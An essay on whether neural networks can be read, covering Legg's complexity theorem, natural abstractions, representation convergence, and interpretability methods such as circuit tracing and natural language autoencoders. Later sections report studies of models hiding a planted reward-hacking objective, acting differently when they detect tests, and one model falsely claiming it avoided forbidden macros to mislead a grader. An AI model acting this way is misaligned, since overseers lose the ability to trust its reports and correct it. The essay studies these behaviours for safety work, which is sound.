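Wyeth thinks that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. One of his reasons is that compression removes patterns. Any pattern in a description makes a shorter description possible, so the shortest possible description has no patterns left. If understanding is a form of compression, a mind with very deep knowledge would look random from the outside. Today's networks are well short of that limit. Image networks, for example, contain neurons that detect curves at many angles, and one explanation covers all of them.

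Wyeth also relies on a theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next bit, and its complexity K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses. It learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Legg proved the following for every n:

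if predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less, then K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that does not depend on n or p. Apart from that constant, a predictor that can learn everything up to a million bits of complexity must have at least a million bits of complexity itself.

For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, a predictor might guess 0 first and then always guess the bit it has just seen. The first bit is then 1, which makes the predictor guess 1 next, so the second bit is 0. Continuing this way gives the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and the predictor gets every bit wrong.

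The same construction works against every other predictor. A program that generates the defeating sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to output the opposite of each prediction, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, any sequence that defeats it must have complexity greater than n, so K(p) + c must also be greater than n, as the theorem states.

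Wyeth applies Legg's theorem to the trained language model, because the algorithm that trains it is fairly simple. The trained model can learn many kinds of pattern from the text it is given, without any change to its weights. Wyeth takes the theorem to suggest that anything so good at learning must be highly complex.

The theorem supports this objection less than it seems to, because it is about predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity, and nobody has shown that a language model can do anything like that. An AI only has to predict the world it is in. Legg also proved that a very simple predictor can learn some enormously complex sequences. For example, if a sequence consists of a million random bits followed by zeros forever, a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right about every bit after the first million.

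The sequences that do require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute. Legg showed that one fixed, simple predictor can learn any sequence for which some program reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps, for all n beyond some point. For the 100th bit, the limit is about 10^30 steps.

But nobody could run this simple predictor. After seeing n bits, it tries every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, so after 100 bits it could need more than 10^60 steps to make its next guess. A practical predictor has to avoid that search, and one way is to store a lot of knowledge in advance. The need to avoid the search is a better reason than the theorem to expect capable systems to be complex.

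Legg notes that similar theorems hold for complexity measures that include running time. Under such a measure, the simple predictor may count as complex, but only because it is slow.

Complexity in Legg's sense also does not make something unreadable. A telephone directory has no short description, but anyone can look up a number in it. The Collatz rule fits on one line (halve a number if it is even, triple it and add 1 if it is odd), but for more than eighty years mathematicians tried and failed to prove that every starting number eventually reaches 1. A powerful predictor could satisfy Legg's theorem by being long, like a directory, and still store its knowledge in a format that people understand.

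Legg also proved that, for any consistent formal system that can express the question, nobody can use the system to prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to a given complexity once that complexity passes some threshold, although such predictors exist. He put the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system, and concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. In *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) similarly saw no hope for an implementable algorithm that could learn any computable data. These results limit what people can build and what they can prove about a learner's power, but they do not rule out a proof that a particular system will never take some specified action.

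### Unreadable knowledge and readable values

Another reply to the objection is that people may not need to read what an AI knows, as long as they can read what it values. In the simplest version, the AI has a world model, which gives the probability P of each outcome of an action, and a separate value function V, which scores the outcomes. It then picks the action with the highest value of

sum over all outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × V(outcome)

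The world model could have a trillion parameters while V fit on a page. Supporters of this idea point out that a superintelligence would understand many things that people don't, so people could never expect to follow its whole world model anyway.

Much early theoretical work on alignment assumed that AI would have separate parts of this kind. Language models don't have them, because training shapes their knowledge and their decisions together in the same weights. The forum post *orthogonality is expensive* gives a reason developers favour systems without this separation. Many agents trained by reward learn directly what to do and never build a separate model to plan with. They need less computation to run than agents that work out a plan for every decision, because most of their computation happens during training. But what they learn for one reward may work badly for another.

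Even with a separate value function V, developers would have to read part of the world model. Suppose V counts healthy people. Developers would have to find the AI's learned concept of a healthy person and check that it matches their own. If the concept responds at strength 1 to a healthy person and 0.01 to a photograph of one, 1,000 photographs count as much as ten people, and the AI may print photographs instead of treating patients because printing is easier. False beliefs can also make simple values dangerous. One commenter on Byrnes's dilemma imagined an AI whose goal is more paperclips and which believes it is in a simulation whose operators will make real paperclips if it takes a particular action. Such a belief might lead the AI to take any action at all.

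The reply still requires interpretability, but it could make the task much smaller. Developers would have to understand the few concepts in V and enough of the AI's beliefs to trust its predictions about them, but not everything it knew about tires. Some people hope to find a similar division inside trained networks and replace the values there, but nobody has shown that a large language model has such a division.

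### Restricting how a system is built

Another commenter on Byrnes's dilemma argued that people make complex things secure by restricting how they build them, not by trying to secure them afterwards. A programmer who uses a suitable language and good habits can often prove things about the resulting software quite easily. It is much harder to prove, for example, that a binary (a program already translated into machine code) downloaded from the internet contains no backdoor. On this view, 175 billion numbers from gradient descent are like the binary, and developers should look for a method that reliably produces harmless systems instead of trying to prove that an existing network is harmless.

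The commenter used the Collatz rule to show how hard it can be to prove simple things about a system that nobody designed for proof. Others objected that mathematicians have proved a good deal about the rule. Computers have also confirmed that it reaches 1 from every starting number up to 2^71, which includes every starting number that fits in 64 bits. But the principle doesn't depend on this example. If a programming language allows only loops that repeat a fixed number of times, every program written in it will eventually stop, however long it is. This is a good answer to the objection that capable systems must be complex, because the guarantee comes from the rules of the language and nobody has to read the program.

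Nobody has found rules that would guarantee anything comparable about an AI's aims. The rule about loops works because "stops" has an exact definition, which "harmless" lacks.

High security also usually requires small systems. Grosse (2019), in *Security at Extreme Scales*, argues that sceptics should be able to verify the security of the systems that control nuclear weapons rather than infer it from a good record. He thinks this will take better use of formal methods and systems that are many orders of magnitude smaller, measured by lines of code, number of authors or overall complexity. Designers can shrink a command system by removing features, but a general AI is useful largely because it knows so much. Removing most of its knowledge would remove much of its value.

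Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* that Deep Blue's engineers would not have put a gear in the machine without knowing what it did. Deep Blue met that standard, but it only played chess. *Constructability* suggests keeping the standard for larger systems by having AI models, with a lot of human guidance, write a plainly coded replacement for themselves.

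### If no readable alternative exists

The objection weakens the case for replacing deep learning, but it doesn't make deep learning any safer. If every capable system is hard to read, switching to another kind won't solve the problem. 1a3orn writes in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* that this conclusion "could be very bad news", especially for people who expect AGI soon and are pessimistic about interpretability.

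Some people who accept the objection therefore want AI development to stop. One programmer in the discussion of Byrnes's dilemma argued that nearly every successful AI algorithm of the past 30 years had been an opaque mass of numbers. He saw no way for systems based on logical rules to catch up, even with decades of work. He thought the remaining options were to halt AI development worldwide and permanently, or to build something more powerful than people and hope it would treat them well, and he strongly favoured the halt. Another participant answered that if systems built on linear algebra would probably kill everyone and logical ones probably wouldn't, people could agree to use logic even though it works worse. This is only an option if the logical system can do enough to be worth building.

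A reader of 1a3orn's essay added that if matrices are the most readable design that works, a change of design is likely to make AIs harder to read, and it might come at a bad time, when today's AIs are helping to design more powerful successors. The architecture change that news reports attributed to GPT-6 Astra would be a mild example, since it would move reasoning out of readable text and back into the activations.

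Yudkowsky and Soares are less sure that nothing more readable is possible. In their online resources for If Anyone Builds It, they say that intelligence is "probably" understandable in principle. The failures so far don't refute this, because they show only that nobody has found a readable design yet. But a design that people might discover in fifty years is little help to someone who expects AGI in five. Someone who expects AGI that soon and accepts the objection can only try to slow AI down or get better at reading matrices. 1a3orn has some hope for reading them, because very simple methods made AI capable and might also work for understanding it.

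## Whether the ideas inside a network are alien to humans

Even someone who could read every number in a network might not understand its thinking. In item 33 of the 2022 list on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example was GPT-3, so the claim applies to the language models of 2020 as well as future superintelligences.

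A network may store a familiar idea in an unfamiliar way. The nine-parameter network stores "both inputs are 1" as ReLU(x + y − 1), and once someone has worked that out, there is nothing more to explain. An idea that people lack is a different problem. In item 36, Yudkowsky gives the example of showing an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could have a correct design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because they don't know the physics. Better tools for reading the design would not help them, though teaching them the physics might. Item 33 is therefore most worrying if networks contain ideas that people lack and could not learn in time.

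### Concepts that the world supplies

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the main argument against item 33. Wentworth set it out in 2021, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, and divided it into three claims:

- Most physical systems have a short summary that contains everything relevant to predicting what happens far away from them.
- Those summaries are the concepts people use every day.
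- Many different kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries.

Imagine 1,000 balls bouncing around a box without losing energy. A full description needs 6,000 numbers, three for each ball's position and three for its velocity. But tiny errors in those numbers grow until they make the description useless for prediction, while the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. If X is the full description, Y is something far away and f(X) is the summary, the claim is that

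P(Y, given X) = P(Y, given f(X))

so someone who knows the summary gains nothing from the other details. A gear is similar. It contains a vast number of atoms, but its angle is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Any mind that wants to predict gearboxes has a reason to represent that angle, whether evolution or gradient descent produced it.

Wentworth called this an empirical hypothesis and wrote that nobody yet had the tools to test it. Commenters on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that even people, whose brains are nearly identical, use different concepts. For example, some ancient cultures had no number zero. Traditional Polynesian navigators imagined a third island and tracked its position against the stars, and Western anthropologists struggled to work out what they meant. One commenter thought "tree" more likely to be natural than "justice",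 which probably depends on instincts particular to how humans evolved.

Wentworth replied that minds need not all use the same abstractions. People on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow because they have never needed one. He claimed that natural abstractions are discrete, so two people who both have a concept of snow can't have slightly different ones. This would explain how people learn a word from a few examples. But a superintelligence could still have many concepts that people have never needed.

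Yudkowsky accepts part of this view. In item 21 he wrote that there is something like a single answer to what the environment is really like, because reality corrects a mind that predicts it wrongly. He thinks nothing similar corrects a mind's goals. Item 21 makes it harder to believe that an AI's picture of the world would be entirely alien, but it does not contradict item 33, because two systems could make the same predictions using different concepts.

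### The curve that Olah drew

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described an intermediate view in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. He warned that it was his own interpretation of what Olah believed. Olah liked to explain his view with a graph of how the readability of models changes as they become more powerful.

The curve of interpretability against performance starts high, because anyone can understand a simple model such as a straight line fitted to data. It then falls. Olah's theory was that models in this dip are too small to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations of them. The curve rises again as models improve and their concepts become crisper, until performance reaches about human level. Beyond that it falls again, because the concepts are still crisp but "quite alien".

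On this view, item 33 could be right about superintelligence but wrong about earlier systems. GPT-3 would be hard to read because its concepts were confused, and better models would be easier to read. Hubinger thought the final drop in readability might not happen if people had AI's help reading the network. He was also less worried about the drop if AI improves gradually, since people could use readable models for some time before they had to deal with unreadable ones.

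There was little evidence for the curve. Olah had found InceptionV1 easier to read than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier, but this supports only part of the rise. No one could test the final fall, because no one had a superhuman general system. The graph also plots ability as a single quantity, but a model can be far better than people at mathematics and worse at something else, which would put it at several points on the curve at once.

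### Whether separately trained networks agree

If networks learn their concepts from the world, networks trained separately should end up with similar ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, regardless of their design or whether they learn from text or images. The paper compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike.

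Huh and colleagues compared a vision model with a language model using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with the language model, then counted how many items were on both lists. Each picture's score is the fraction of the ten that match, so two matches give 0.2, and the overall score is the average. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. With 1,024 pictures, chance alone gives about 0.01. The researchers left open whether 0.16 was strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

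Later tests narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that large models can look alike by accident. Wider layers give some measures of similarity a higher score even for unrelated data, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. The researchers shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times to find a threshold τ that chance rarely exceeds, and then rescaled the score:

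corrected score = (raw score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the raw score is below τ

If τ is 0.25, a raw score of 0.30 becomes about 0.07. Across 204 pairs of models, this correction removed most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure, but stayed near 0.85 for the measure based on nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

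Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even this agreement was coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, because nothing is closer. Among millions, a vision model may choose a car in the same pose while a language model chooses a caption about the same make. When they increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, though text and image models still agreed about broad categories. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The upward trend also did not continue for recent language models when the researchers ranked them by tests of reasoning.

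Some researchers still view the idea of convergence much more favourably. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it "overwhelming", but notes that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) warns that a loose enough standard makes convergence almost trivial. For example, if each of 1,000 pictures is a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions, a linear transformation can usually be found to map those points onto any other set of 1,000 points.

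The failure to match text with images does little to support item 33. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models agreed closely with one another even about fine distinctions within a category, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This agreement doesn't refute item 33 either, because networks could share ideas that people lack. Huh and colleagues discuss a more relevant comparison, between networks and people. In language models trained only on text, the distances between colours closely match how different the colours look to people.

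Extending these results to superintelligence is difficult. Huh and colleagues suggest that models converge because the more tasks a model must handle, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. If so, systems that handle tasks beyond any person might converge on concepts that no person has. The same pressure that makes today's models similar would then cause the second fall in Olah's curve.

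### Languages and sums

Huh and colleagues describe earlier work suggesting that language models share concepts across languages. Researchers connected an encoder trained in one language, such as English, to a decoder trained in another, such as French, although the two networks had never been trained together. To connect them, the researchers described each text by how similar it was to a fixed set of reference texts, since these similarities were much the same in both networks.

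In 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked for features shared between languages inside a single model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three cases, and other features determined the language of the answer. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large as in a smaller model, which fits the rising part of Olah's curve.

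These are human concepts, so GPT-3's successors are not alien in every respect. But the shared features may have come from training the models to predict words that people chose using human concepts, rather than from the structure of the world. Finding these features also doesn't test whether a model has ideas that no language has a word for.

Arithmetic shows how strange a method for a familiar task can be. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a very small transformer that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It had turned each number into an angle, as on a clock with 113 hours, and used trigonometry to combine the angles. For inputs a and b, it scored each possible answer c with a sum of terms of the form

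cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for several whole numbers k. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Nobody had taught the network this method, and few people would think of it, but every part of it was already in mathematics textbooks. Other researchers then found that small changes to the design could lead similar networks to a different method, so even simple addition doesn't force every network into the same procedure.

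Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds 36 and 59 in an unusual way. One set of features estimates that the total is near 92. Another determines that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. The model described a human method that it had not used, so a network can seem less alien in conversation than it is inside.

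The researchers could make sense of these methods because they already knew what addition was and could check every answer. They would have neither advantage with a computation whose purpose nobody understood.

### What chess networks know

DeepMind's AlphaZero became far stronger at chess than any person by playing only against itself, so any human concepts inside it did not come from imitation. The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts* describes a study that found many such concepts and tracked how they developed. The network learned the value of the pieces first, then basic opening knowledge in a short burst, which it refined over hundreds of thousands of further training steps. This is good evidence for natural abstraction, at least in a game whose rules define the pieces for every player.

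*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reached a gloomier conclusion about a different network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The researchers trained probes to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, in four of its 18 layers. The probes were generally right 70% to 85% of the time in the early layers but only 50% to 65% by layer 15. The paper calls the later representations "alien".

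That word overstates the evidence. A late layer has to produce a move, and it may have discarded information no longer needed for that. A person who has decided to move a knight may likewise have stopped thinking about the centre. The probes show that human concepts become harder to find, but they don't show that concepts unknown to people have replaced them.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for such concepts directly. They compared lines of play that it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a direction **v** in its activations that separated them:

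**v** · (activations in the better line) > **v** · (activations in the worse line)

The same general approach recovered familiar concepts about the pieces with 95% to 99% accuracy. To find new concepts that people might be able to learn, Schut and colleagues tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each candidate from example positions. They discarded the 97.6% of candidates that failed this test. They also looked for concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

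Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. This is the best evidence so far that people can learn from the inside of a superhuman network. It is also a small-scale version of what Olah called microscope AI, in which people study a network for the knowledge it contains instead of letting it act.

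The experiment was very small. Judging by the percentages, each round probably had 12 or 16 puzzles. If so, the last grandmaster improved by one puzzle. Schut and colleagues describe no control group, so some of the gain may have come from practice or easier puzzles. The grandmasters also only had to find AlphaZero's moves, which they might have done without being able to explain the idea behind them.

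The discarded 97.6% of candidate concepts matter most for item 33. Some were probably noise or faults in the method, but others may have been real concepts that a weaker player could not learn from examples. An experiment that selects concepts for being easy to teach can't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people are unable to learn. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world, and the network's knowledge was limited to chess. A general superintelligence might use new ideas in every science, and no one would be an expert in all of them.

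People may not need all those ideas to check whether a plan would kill anyone. But a system that planned to cover the Earth with factories might never consider people. Someone who did not understand the factories could then miss the danger, just as the thirteenth-century reader could not tell that the air would come out cold.

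## How much of a network researchers can now read

When Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in March 2023 that people had no idea how to decode anything inside large AI systems, researchers had already explained one tiny network almost completely, a transformer that adds numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. Neel Nanda and colleagues found a formula that matched its answers, then tested whether the network relied on it. When they deleted the parts of the network's internal signals that the formula did not use, the answers stayed right. When they deleted the parts it did use, the network failed. But this network had one task and only 12,769 possible inputs, while a language model handles many tasks and vastly more inputs.

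In 2024 Anthropic found recognisable features at a much larger scale by training sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei puts the number of features at over 30 million. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, of which 30 million would be at most about 3%. The features also affected behaviour. When researchers strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But identifying features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer.

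### Tracing one answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for following those steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which move information between words, and a block of neurons, which processes it. Because most neurons have mixed meanings, the researchers first trained a substitute for the blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts a block's output from its input, so its features can replace the neurons. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and all later ones. The version for Haiku had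 30 million features.

In a smaller model with 18 layers, swapping in the largest transcoder left the most likely next word unchanged on only half of the test prompts, which excluded those where the original model was wrong or very confident. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term at each point, equal to the difference between the real block's output and the transcoder's, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. These corrections guarantee that the patched version gives exactly the same output as the original, but it could still be computing that output in a different way.

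Next comes a graph of the patched version. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next words. Each arrow between two features has a strength:

strength = (activation of the first feature) × (weight of its connection to the second)

The values on the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of weight 0.6 to a feature for saying "Austin", so it contributes 1.2. If a "capital" feature contributes another 0.8, the total input is 2.0, and 60% of it comes from "Texas".

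About a hundred features are active on each word, so even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning step keeps the nodes and arrows that most affect the output. It typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses only 20% of the explained behaviour, but it can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. A researcher then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and groups similar features by hand.

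Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, the Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. There was also a shortcut that skipped the middle step. The graph only describes the substitute, so the researchers tested it by changing the original model:

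- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the features for saying a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals.
- Suppressing the Texas features and switching on California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, made it answer "Sacramento".

The same method showed Haiku planning a rhyme. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had begun the next line. Suppressing them changed how the poem ended, but only when done at the line break. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

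Anthropic's researchers estimate that they got a satisfying account for roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and even those covered a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, adds that a person needed a few hours to understand a circuit, even for prompts of tens of words. An AI agent can write tens of words in a second or two.

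Copying the attention patterns also limits the graph, which shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. In one example, a smaller model related to Haiku had to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". "National" seemed to have almost no influence on the answer, and the researchers suspect that its influence ran through the attention patterns.

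The Dallas experiment nevertheless provides a tested explanation of an intermediate step in a commercial model. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could tell whether a system was planning to kill people, as Yudkowsky asked, because the only plan in these examples was to find a rhyme for "grab it".

### A search for a hidden objective

That same month, another group at Anthropic tested whether people could find a model's motive without knowing in advance what it was. They trained a version of Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the programs that score an AI's answers during training. According to the study, for example, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was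 doing so. Its hidden objective was to get high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model, and three of them found the objective. The successful teams had the model's weights and its training data. They used sparse autoencoders, searched the data and tried to trick the model into revealing the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective. Amodei counts the result as practical experience in using interpretability to find flaws.

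It is less clear how much interpretability contributed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, praises the exercise but points out that a small fraction of the training documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate search for them. A model that developed a dangerous aim by itself might have no training documents that described the aim.

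### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that needs much less interpretation by hand. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to read. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation (here, the whole list of numbers at one layer for one word) and writes a short description in English. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for getting close:

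share explained = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the pair reduces it to 3, the share explained is 0.7. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score does not reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers produced garbled text while their scores went up. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from the style of those summaries.

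The researchers used the rabbit poem to check whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. At the line break, the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 described a coming rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two activations to the model's own activation changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

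Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They studied models trained to conceal a secret word. In most cases, they recovered the word by describing in natural language the difference between each model's activations and those of the original it was trained from.

### Internal readings in safety assessments

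Anthropic was already using models' internal activations to assess them before it had NLAs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being under evaluation, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses this as its main example of useful interpretability. It notes that the direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, but says this probably doesn't explain the result.

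In 2026 Anthropic used NLAs to assess Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the other language long before the answer began, often before anything in the prompt suggested it. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language.

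Another case involved possible deception. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the calculator disagreed. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 beforehand. Deception appeared in the descriptions only when the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. Circuit tracing confirmed that the model had computed the answer beforehand, but not that it had no plan to deceive.

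During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and wrote in its program that it hadn't. According to the descriptions, this statement was meant to mislead a grader, but none of that reasoning appeared in what the model wrote.

Anthropic also checked how often its models suspected a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives these figures for Claude:

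| Setting | Share with signs of suspecting a test |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 26% |
| Real conversations whose users allowed training on them | less than 1% |

Claude never said it suspected it was being tested in the destructive-actions test. Nobody can check these figures against what the model represented, so the researchers tested whether they changed in the expected direction. Making the tests more realistic tended to lower them, and artificially strengthening the model's signal for being under evaluation raised them. The researchers sampled 50 words from each response and counted the response if the description of even one mentioned a test, so 26% is the share of responses counted, not how sure the model was. In a test where the model could resort to blackmail, this procedure found less awareness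 of being tested than the model had openly expressed.

The researchers also repeated the hidden-objective exercise with AI agents as the investigators and withheld the training data. Agents with NLAs found the motive between 12% and 15% of the time. Agents without them succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is better evidence than the original exercise that someone can read a motive from a model's activations, because the agents could not search for the incriminating documents. But the success rate is low for a motive that someone had deliberately planted. The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. When they trained an NLA on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions never mentioned reward models.

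The verbaliser generates about 500 fragments of text for each activation, so using the method on every word of a long transcript or to monitor a whole training run would take too much computation to be practical.

### When a description is useful but false

NLA descriptions often contain invented details. For the rabbit poem, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. By comparing claims about the text with the text itself, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description's general theme was more reliable than its specifics, and that claims which recurred over several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. A claim that the model was trying to mislead a grader can't be checked this way, so no one knows whether the same patterns hold for such claims.

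*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the problem is in the training goal. A description can contain enough information to pick out the right activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, a party guest can successfully point someone out as "the man drinking champagne" even if the man's glass contains sparkling water. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, descriptions from an early version of the method identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple probes were better at classifying what the activations contained.

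Training may also teach the two copies to communicate in ways that mislead a reader. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested this in an artificial setting where the researchers knew exactly what each activation contained. The pairs consistently developed private codes, which were false statements that the reconstructor relied on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of codes in their own NLAs, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly lowered the scores. But a translation can preserve a false statement, so this test could miss that kind of code.

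Researchers also disagree about whether the descriptions contain more invented details as training continues. Anthropic found a substantial but roughly constant rate of false claims. In other models, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but also gained more unsupported details. Training on the whole range of activations that fit a description, instead of a single one, slowed the growth of these details.

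Some of what a model computes may be impossible to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. If plans have to pass through the small set, they should be easier to read. A method that works through language might miss a habit that never passes through it.

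### Where simple probes did better

Sparse autoencoders, the basis of much of this work, had already done badly on a practical test. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect prompts from users who wanted help with something harmful. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, wording designed to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of words in a dangerous question. The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 more, with different jailbreaks.

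They expected a detector built from a few clean features to cope better with unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary probe, which can use every number in the activations and so might latch onto accidents of the training examples. They found the opposite:

| Detector | Result on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | Nearly perfect |
| One feature from a sparse autoencoder | Much worse, and could not fit even the training examples |
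| About 20 features | Distinctly worse |
| Ordinary probe on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations | Significantly worse |

The last row suggests that the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent, since the same kind of probe worked on the original activations. Further training on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Sparse autoencoders did help the researchers find flaws in their data, such as formatting differences that revealed which prompts were harmful. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could do this about as well.

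Such failures may happen partly because a sparse autoencoder can rebuild activations well without finding the features that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on artificial data with known features. Three explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The paper also found that, on real models, autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values rebuilt activations about as well as fully trained ones. These results are also a reason not to read much into an NLA's score of 0.7.

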